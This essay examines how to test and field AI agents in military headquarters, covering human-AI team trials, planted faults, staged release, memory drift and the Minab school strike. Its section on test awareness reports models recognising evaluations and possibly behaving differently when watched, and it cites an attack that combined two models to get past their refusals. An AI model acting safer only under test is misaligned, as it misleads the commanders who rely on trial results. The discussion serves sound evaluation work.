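In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology firms, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing any supplier's AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, is a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The harness should let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and both together. It should also provide repeatable simulations of stress and damaged networks. The central requirement, quoted by Michael Peck of Defense News, is to assess whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

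This is the right comparison, but the average pair in both meta-analyses would fail it. A commander also couldn't decide what to do from a failure alone. If the pair does worse than the agent alone, removing the person would raise the average score, but the law or the commander may require a person to decide. The pair then only has to beat people alone. A person may also lower the average score while preventing a few disasters, so commanders need to see grave errors separately from the average for people alone, the agent alone and the pair.

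The Pentagon had already acknowledged the gap. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook published in February, describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that September, acknowledges that its models and measures for such teams were "not yet comprehensive or mature". The second guidebook also excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it seems not to cover an advisory system like Agent Network.

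### Setting up the comparison

Testers can start with three matched scenarios, such as night watches with the same number of vehicles, decoys and sensor gaps but different names and terrain. Each crew works one watch with its usual tools and another with the agent, and the agent also works the scenarios alone. Testers should rotate which scenario goes with which condition, and which condition comes first, so that neither practice nor an easy scenario favours one condition.

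When the agent works alone, nobody answers its handbacks, so this condition also tests the fallback state. Each time the agent hands a decision back, whether alone or with a crew, testers should record the answer it would have given. Otherwise they can't tell which handbacks were needed. Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute because it may answer differently.

A useful fourth condition would have crews work with the agent while its warnings are switched off. Comparing their results with those of the normal pair would show how much the warnings contribute.

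Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 200 decisions an hour, the difference is about 19 reviews an hour. If each review took four minutes, the additional work would occupy more than one extra person.

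### Inserting known faults

Testers can insert mistakes instead of waiting for the agent to make them, because waiting takes too long and they may not recognise the agent's own mistakes. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which concerns AI judgement in science, sets out a procedure that would also work here. Testers first establish the right answer independently and keep a verified reference copy, then make one known change, so that any difference in the crew's decision has one likely cause.

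A trial needs errors that the agent flags, errors that it doesn't flag, and false warnings about right answers. Where testers insert the fault also affects what they test. If they put a decoy into the sensor feed, they test whether the agent detects it and what the officer does next. If they change the agent's finished label from "bus" to "troop carrier", they test only the officer, but they know exactly what she saw.

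Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, inserted faults into a coding agent's work to test the 36 people overseeing it. Some of the code was right, some visibly failed the supplied checks, and some passed them but had a hidden defect. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first-round results.

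In 79 per cent of the failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking officers whether they are satisfied with their checks therefore cannot replace testing them with inserted faults. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the task without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. A supervisor looking at activity logs could mistake this for idleness.

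Testers should insert faults without warning and after long quiet periods. In the coding study, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. These numbers are small, and detection was about the same overall before and after a visible failure. But if alertness fades this quickly, a trial with many faults close together will make crews look better than they are.

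A run of good advice can also lead people to accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The supposed AI was right about the first 10 mammograms, to establish its credibility, then wrong about 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The advice was wrong far more often than a good agent's would be, so readers had more chances to become suspicious than officers normally would.

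Trials with realistic quiet periods take a lot of crew time. Collecting 100 faults takes 1,200 hours at one fault per 12-hour watch, compared with 100 hours at one fault an hour. A sensible compromise is to give some crews frequent faults and others rare ones. If crews detect a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer, they will probably do worse in service than they did even in the trials with rare faults.

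In later watches, testers should raise the tempo in steps until the crew can no longer keep up, so that commanders learn its limit. They should also cut communications at the worst moments, such as after the agent has handed back a decision but before the officer's order has gone out. The crew passes if the fallback state takes effect, neighbouring units know about it, and nobody carries out an outdated order when the link returns.

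### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Missed handbacks | Share of the agent's errors that it didn't hand back |
| Needless handbacks | Share of the agent's right answers that it handed back |
| Time to a sound decision | Time from the first available evidence until the unit has the right order |
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of wrong recommendations that people followed |
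| Right advice rejected | Share of right recommendations that people overruled |
| Final outcome | Share of cases that ended correctly, with grave errors listed separately |

An agent that follows its handback threshold correctly will still hand back some decisions it would have got right. Testers should therefore compare the rate of these needless handbacks with the rate expected at the chosen threshold, instead of aiming for zero.

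Some crews will never reach a sound decision. Testers should count those cases as missed deadlines, because leaving them out would make the slowest crews look faster.

The two advice measures should be read together, because an officer who rejects all advice never accepts wrong advice. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. A careful officer corrects 40 of the 50 errors but also overrules 5 per cent of the right answers, replacing about 48 of them with wrong ones. The pair makes about 58 errors, compared with 50 for the agent alone. This may partly explain why pairs tend to do worse than a strong AI. But most commanders would still want her there if the 40 errors she corrected included the buses.

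*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring how strongly human and AI errors are correlated, and describes correlated errors as the most dangerous kind. If an agent and a crew each misidentify 5 per cent of vehicles independently, both will be wrong about the same vehicle once in 400 cases. If the same decoys fool both, both could be wrong as often as once in 20. The people-only and AI-only trials can reveal this overlap before anyone puts the two together.

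### Working out the combined error

Suppose the agent fails in 5 per cent of cases and flags 80 per cent of its failures. In 1,000 cases, that gives 40 flagged failures and 10 unflagged ones. At normal tempo, people correct 90 per cent of the flagged failures and 40 per cent of the unflagged ones. At high tempo, they correct 60 and 10 per cent respectively.

| Tempo | Flagged failures left | Unflagged failures left | Total wrong |
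|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 6 | 10 (1.0%) |
| High | 16 | 9 | 25 (2.5%) |

The agent is equally accurate and flags the same share of its failures in both rows, but the final error rate is two and a half times as high in the second. These rates are invented, although the 40 per cent is close to the 39 per cent in the coding study, where people fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects.

The best remedy also depends on the tempo. At normal tempo, most remaining errors are unflagged, so a better detector helps. Flagging 90 per cent of failures would cut the total from 10 to 7.5. At high tempo, the same improvement would cut it only from 25 to 22.5, because people fail to correct so many flagged failures. Adding enough staff to bring the correction rate for flagged failures back to 90 per cent would cut the total to 13.

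Without warnings, officers would have to find all 50 failures themselves. If they corrected the same share as they now do of unflagged failures, 30 errors would remain at normal tempo and 45 at high tempo. The warnings therefore prevent 20 errors at either tempo, unless officers check less carefully because they expect a warning. The fourth condition would help to show whether they do.

The sum leaves out errors that people add. Suppose the agent also hands back 95 of its 950 right answers, and people get 5 per cent of these wrong at normal tempo and 15 per cent at high tempo. That adds about 5 errors at normal tempo and 14 at high tempo, which raises the total error rates to about 1.5 and 3.9 per cent. People may also overrule right answers that the agent did not hand back.

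The sum also assumes that the agent fails equally often at both tempos. A surge often comes with jamming or decoys, and if the agent's failure rate doubled to 10 per cent, the high-tempo figure would double to 5 per cent, even before counting the errors people add. The sum counts a correct answer that arrives too late as a success, and it treats all errors as equal. An agent that acts without review may also do damage before anyone can correct an unflagged failure. Testers should therefore measure the final error rate directly and use the sum to find where the errors come from.

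### Faults in live work

Crews change after a trial ends, so testing needs to continue during ordinary work, as it does for airport baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. People detect fewer threats when threats are rare, so the added images make them more common and also give screeners feedback (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

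Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the fakes. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught every unrealistic fake because it looked fake, their hit rate on the others would have been about 82 per cent. They judged 65 per cent of the fakes among loose items in trays to be unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of those in bags. Officers could rate how realistic faults for a headquarters are in the same way before anyone uses them.

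A fake convoy could do much more harm than a fake gun, since it might divert a real drone or start a real strike. Testers could reduce the danger by limiting live faults to minor, reversible decisions and using software to stop any resulting order from leaving the headquarters. A safety officer should know about every fault and be able to cancel it at once. The software should keep the fault out of the agent's memory and away from neighbouring units. Strike decisions should be tested only in exercises or in replays of old feeds on a separate network.

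Even then, an officer might dismiss a real warning as another test. Crews need a firm rule to treat every case as real until the software reveals that the fault was planted. The software should then send them back to the original case, which may contain a real error that the fake one distracted them from.

Headquarters can also learn from errors that occur naturally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, what defects it had, and whether people found them during review, afterwards, or once the work was in use. An armed force could keep the same kind of log. The log would miss errors that nobody discovers, so it could supplement tests with inserted faults but not replace them.

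### When people or models know they are being tested

Crews in a trial are probably more alert than crews on an ordinary night. The rise from 28 to 51 per cent in the coding study may partly reflect practice, but people may also have done better because they learned that somebody was counting their misses. The 28 per cent figure is probably the better guide to a crew that nobody has tested lately. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing a neutral condition with an announced audit, and a headquarters could do this by announcing faults on some watches but not on others.

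AI models can often recognise a test too, at least when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These results don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

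The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing how strongly models registered a test altered their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

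Reading an agent's answers won't establish whether it has detected that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signals in six open-weight models that separated tests from ordinary conversation, but at least 94 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of this distinction. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

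None of these studies measured handback. An agent that hands back more decisions when it recognises a test would look safer in a trial than it is in service. Testers can check for this by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. For example, military exercise messages often carry the word "exercise", which testers can remove from the agent's inputs while keeping it on everything that leaves the test network. If the handback rate changes, the trial result is a poor guide to service. If it doesn't, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, so testers should also compare its handback rate in the trial with its rate on similar live cases.

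## Deciding to field the system and when to test again

A trial tests one version of a system with particular crews on particular days. The system a commander receives will run on live feeds, build up months of its own notes in memory, and face an enemy who may have studied it. The decision to field it therefore depends on an argument that the tested and fielded systems are similar enough for the trial results to apply, and someone has to keep checking that argument after the system is fielded.

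Reliance on simulation is a common weakness in the case for fielding a system. In August 2020, an AI agent won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't do, and the agent made head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. From December 2022, DARPA flew later agents of this kind in a modified F-16. They behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

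Even an agent that only plans may do worse in the field than in simulation, because simulated reports tend to be more complete and timely than real ones. Testers can estimate the gap by running matched scenarios in a simulator and in a field exercise, with both the agent and the staff. Suppose the agent gets 92 per cent of decisions right in simulation and 85 per cent in the field, while the staff go from 90 to 87. The agent's two-point lead in simulation becomes a two-point shortfall in the field, which testing only in a simulator would have missed.

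### What the review of test methods found

Richard and colleagues give the fullest account of why test results may not carry over to agents. They sorted their 240 practices by what each one measures (robustness or security, for example) and by whether testers use it on components, on the whole system or after deployment. They then examined each practice for assumptions about what it tests and found eight, which they divided into four groups.

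| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It builds new actions out of the tools it has |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses its sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after certification |
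| Stability | Repeated trials come from one steady process | Small differences grow from step to step |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes without any declaration |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Subagents exchange text that no tester wrote |
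| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | It changes, delegates and leaves less time to step in |

For the first three groups, Richard and colleagues list ten narrower claims that testers might still support. Three concern specifiability: the agent has a bounded role, testers can recognise a bad trajectory behind a good answer, and software checks the most serious actions against rules before they take effect. Three concern stability: testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and correct it within the time the mission allows. The other four concern multiple agents working together. Testers would have to show that confidence in the parts extends to the whole, and that they can observe what the agents pass to each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only when the agents work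 together.

According to the review, four kinds of claim are recoverable if the methods mature: bounded envelopes, correctness judged over the trajectory, rules enforced while the agent runs, and a measured range of variation between runs. The enforced rules seem the most solid, because they don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Software can block any strike proposal that lacks a recent check of the register of protected sites, however the agent arrived at the proposal. But rules have to be precise, and a commander's intent is usually too imprecise to enforce this way. For example, nobody can write "keep the main effort protected" as a check that covers every case.

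Claims about groups of agents look weaker. In one planning scenario, separate subagents produce a feasible supply plan, a sound strike option and a well-aimed reconnaissance plan, but each assumes a different timetable, so the combined plan fails. The review also cites an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests when used alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a headquarters workflow, but it shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe when used together.

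Richard and colleagues reasoned from public documents and interviewed about a dozen experts they found through personal contacts. They ran no experiments and did not assess supervisability. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. We therefore can't tell from the review how often a tested agent will fail in service. Its point about memory doesn't need an experiment, though, because a procedure that requires new tests only after a declared change can't detect undeclared changes.

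### An agent that changes without an update

Suppose an agent that maintains a picture of coastal waters passes its tests in March. In April a patrol wrongly reports that the small boats off a headland are fishing, and the agent records the area as a fishing ground. By June it gives radar contacts there a low priority. The model and software are the same as in March, so the configuration record shows no change and the March results remain formally valid.

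Repeating the March tests might not reveal the problem either. If testers clear the agent's memory first, as they should for independent trials, they will be testing the March system again, and it will pass. They need to test a copy of the agent with the memory it has built up in service.

In one method Richard and colleagues describe, testers keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the memory it had when it passed, and replay a sample of live inputs through the twin and the fielded agent. If the twin gives the radar contacts a high priority and the fielded agent repeatedly gives them a low one, the fielded agent's memory is the likely cause. Testers can then remove one memory at a time and rerun the case until they find the entry responsible. If both copies do badly, the enemy or the conditions have probably changed. When the two differ, testers still have to establish which answer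 was right, because a useful memory should make the fielded agent better than its twin.

Correcting the mistake can be harder than finding it. Deleting the patrol's report may leave the words "fishing ground" in a summary, in a subagent's notes and in a plan that another headquarters has already received. Testers can withdraw a report during an exercise and time how long it takes for every conclusion that depended on it to change. If that takes an hour and the agent issues new priorities every ten minutes, it will issue about six sets based on a report already known to be false.

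Freezing the memory would keep the March evidence valid, but the agent could no longer pass the current picture on to an officer coming on watch, which is much of the reason for having it. A compromise is to freeze the parts of the system that act and let the memory change within limits. This reduces the retesting but doesn't eliminate it, because a frozen component can still act badly on a bad memory.

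### Releasing the system in stages

Armed forces can limit the damage from a wrong decision to field by giving the agent influence gradually. The agent can start with silent running, in which it works on live data but the staff don't see its output. Testers compare its answers with the staff's decisions and, where the facts emerge later, with those too. This lets them test the agent against real enemies at little risk.

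Silent running takes longer than the number of decisions suggests. An agent that makes 200 decisions an hour makes 2,400 in a 12-hour watch, but they share the same weather, sensors and enemy. If the correlation between decisions in a watch is only 0.05, the 2,400 provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent trials. Ruling out a grave-error rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without such an error, so the agent would need about 15 watches without a grave error, and more if testers can't establish the truth in every case. Silent running also leaves part of the job untested, because the agent can't redirect a real sensor without affecting the operation, and no officer responds to its handbacks.

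In the next stage, one headquarters receives the agent's advice, at first only on questions where a mistake is easy to reverse. In a random sample of cases, officers should write down their own answer before seeing the agent's. This preserves a human baseline, which would be lost once everyone started from the agent's draft. The stage is limited to one headquarters because copies of an agent share the same faults, so a mistake that misleads one brigade could mislead all of them at once.

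In the last stage, the agent takes limited action. It might move one drone within one sector, with software outside the agent enforcing the boundary and the fallback state already tested. Commanders should decide beforehand what conditions the agent must meet to move up a stage. They should also decide what would move it back, because it is hard to take a popular tool away from a busy staff without an agreed reason.

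At every stage, somebody has to monitor the agent's behaviour as well as its input data. Useful measures include its handback rate, the sources it consults and how often officers overrule it. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor which keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. Suppose the handback rate starts at 12 per cent and falls by 0.2 percentage points a week, and the alarm is set for a change of more than one point. A monitor that compares each week with the last will never raise the alarm, although the rate will be down to 1.6 per cent after a year. A monitor that compares each week with the original trial will raise it in the sixth week.

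### Expiry dates, retesting and the person who accepts the risk

Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding becomes a continuing decision, based on evidence that has a named owner and expires under defined conditions. They borrow these ideas from fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where systems also change or wear out in service.

A rough calculation can set the date of the next test. Suppose a trial shows that the agent is at most two points worse than the staff, and commanders will accept a gap of five. If experience with similar agents suggests that performance could fall by up to one point a month, the trial result should be treated as out of date after three months. Nobody has good figures for how fast agents on a military staff get worse, so the first intervals between tests should be short, and testers can lengthen them if repeat trials find little change.

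Some events should end the evidence earlier:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model | The comparison with staff, the agent's confidence and the handback rule |
| A new tool, data source or subagent | The whole assembly, because a test of the new part alone says little about the group |
| Behaviour outside the range seen in trials | The cause, then every function it affects |
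| A new theatre or enemy tactic | Performance, confidence and novelty alarms under the new conditions |
| A smaller or less experienced crew | The team trials |

Full retesting after every small update would be so slow that people would be tempted to skip it. American medical regulators let manufacturers agree in advance on a range of changes and how they will check each one. An armed force could do the same for changes such as a new map format, but require a full trial for a new model. Deciding how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest is harder, and Richard and colleagues list this as unsolved.

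The person who accepts the remaining risk usually works outside the test organisation and weighs the evidence against need, cost and time. That person should sign a document that lists what testers did and didn't try, when the evidence expires and what happens if the agent stops. The signature means little unless the same person can suspend the system. It would also help if their career didn't depend mainly on how fast they field new tools.

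### The rules

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing before fielding and further testing after changes. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An agent that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strikes therefore falls outside the definition, even if the officer accepts every recommendation.

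*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for an update. A sharper definition of a weapon would solve only part of the problem for a staff agent, because the agent can influence a strike without being part of any weapon.

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and its two 2025 guidebooks address the subject more directly. The guidebooks are advisory. Richard and colleagues also found that monitoring practice is more mature for input data than for agents' behaviour.

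The January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day goal for new models, which leaves little time for the tests above. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can't waive operational testing of major programmes, because Congress has made it law, but the manual and the guidebooks don't have that protection.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars and calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But it assigns no office or money to this work, while repeating the demand for new models within a month. It therefore doesn't tell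 a commander who signs off on the evidence for an agent.

The pressure has continued. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target for a new Autonomous Warfare Command's first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command focuses mainly on drones, but it will need staffs and software to direct them.

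Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, which is closer to the named owner that agents need. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for well-defined uses, testing over a system's whole life, and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways, but they set no common pass mark. That could cause trouble when allied agents work together. As Richard and colleagues note, the certified list of connected systems goes out of date as soon as another nation's system joins, and it becomes less clear which nation is responsible for the result.

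### AI in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI extensively to choose targets in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose the weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command also used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours. They report that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

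Accounts differ on what Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be accurate if officers turned those points into targets. The officers' share of the judgement depends on how much they checked, which the totals don't show. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers may have shared the work, and some targets had probably been on file for years.

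On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The United States opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

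The error fairly clearly came from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards because the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images had for years shown separate walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody updated the database, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder also describes a missed note identifying the site as a school.

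People also seem to have ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the software gave warnings before the strike, and the failure came afterwards, when nobody was required to act on them.

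The AI's part is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error probably was. In September, officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the failures included outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The later account draws on a longer inquiry, but it comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon hasn't published the findings that would confirm it.

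The two accounts are compatible. A person failed to update a record, and a system that relied on the record may have put the site at the top of a list before anyone could question it. But "recommended" could mean that a model assessed the site, or only that software ranked an entry already labelled "military". It isn't publicly known which happened, whether Claude was involved with this target, or what the approving officers had on their screens. Nor is it known whether a slower staff without AI would have caught the error. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without the involvement of modern AI, also after databases failed to show what the building was.

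Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These old figures are a reason to test newer versions against analysts in bad weather, but they don't settle what went wrong at Minab, where the military seems to have known where the building was but was wrong about what it was for.

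The findings reached Central Command in April, and an official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years, according to KEYT. International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) says that in October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. It still did not seem to be public in early December. Until it is, other armed forces can't use the best-documented failure of its kind to improve their own tests.

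Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could help. Software that compared each target with public maps, an idea The Decoder mentions, might well have flagged the school, but if officers had already dismissed several alerts, they might have dismissed that one too. A stronger safeguard would be a rule that keeps any target with expired intelligence off the strike list until a named officer checks it or overrides the block in writing. At ten minutes each, checking all 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 14 people, and much of the work could have been done before the war.

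### Fielding fast or testing first

Supporters of fast fielding have a good argument that delay carries risks too. If an agent makes fewer grave errors than the present staff, every month of testing leaves the worse performer in charge. Some evidence also comes only from use, since no exercise reproduces a real enemy or a real night shift. An army that waits for complete evidence about a model may get it after the model is obsolete, and an opponent may act sooner.

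Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were overdue to go, and that military advantage comes from adopting a technology widely, not from having it first. But they object that the department hasn't built the means to evaluate what it adopts. In May it went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in test staff or facilities. They add that rushing can backfire, because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has mapped, and then work around it. They also write that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status.

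Some of their evidence is weaker, though the case for testing doesn't depend on it. They cite a benchmark on which models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, but it dates from 2025 and tested older models on recall, not staff work.

Whether to field an untested agent depends partly on how quickly its errors would come to light. In an invented example, a staff makes 10,000 decisions a month, 20 of them grave errors. An untested agent would make either 10 grave errors or 40, and commanders think there is an 80 per cent chance that it would make 10. Fielding it at once would change the expected number of grave errors by 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20, a reduction of four a month. Waiting a month for a test that gives a definite answer would leave the number at 20 for that month. Fielding at once would be the better choice if a bad agent's errors came to light within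 a month of use.

If errors took six months to come to light, the result would reverse. Fielding the agent at once would prevent 24 errors on average over the six months, while testing it for one month and then fielding it only if it is the better kind would prevent 40. The case for learning in use is therefore strongest for tasks with quick and visible outcomes, such as estimating when supplies will arrive, and weakest for strikes, where a wrong target may never be discovered. The Minab database entry was wrong for years, and outsiders learned of it only because the building was full of children.

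Silent running eases the disagreement somewhat, because it provides evidence from live work without exposing operations to the system's mistakes. Some testing can also fit within the 30-day goal. If the scenarios are still sealed and the staff's tools haven't changed, testers can compare each new model's results with the human results they already have. Team trials need fresh crews, because officers respond to the particular mistakes a model makes. Testing a hundred planted faults, at one per 12-hour watch, would take five crews 20 days. A month is just about enough to find a new model's faults, with almost no time left to fix them.

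### What human control requires

The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately flexible. A commander may exercise that judgement by approving each strike, or by setting the rules under which a missile defence system fires on its own when there is no time to seek approval. Many states and campaigners instead want "meaningful human control", a term meant to exclude approval that is only a formality. It has no agreed definition, so its supporters can disagree about whether a particular headquarters meets the standard.

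Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, EconoTimes reports. If so, the formal requirement for human approval was met and the school was still hit, because the person approving the strike apparently relied on the same false record as the software.

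Davidovic would conclude that agents shouldn't do fusion for lethal operations. Excluding them would remove the risk of an agent shaping the picture unnoticed, but it wouldn't have corrected the database, and it would give up a system that might detect the playground. A less drastic rule would require the approving officer to have some evidence that didn't come through the agent, enough time to look at it, and the standing to refuse without proving the system wrong.

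Approval rates alone can't show whether officers have this kind of control. Richard and colleagues observe that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, and they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting bad recommendations among the real ones can help tell these two causes apart. For example, officers might approve 99 per cent of real recommendations. If they also reject 18 of 20 planted bad ones, the high approval rate probably reflects a good agent. If they reject only two, the agent is in practice making the decisions.
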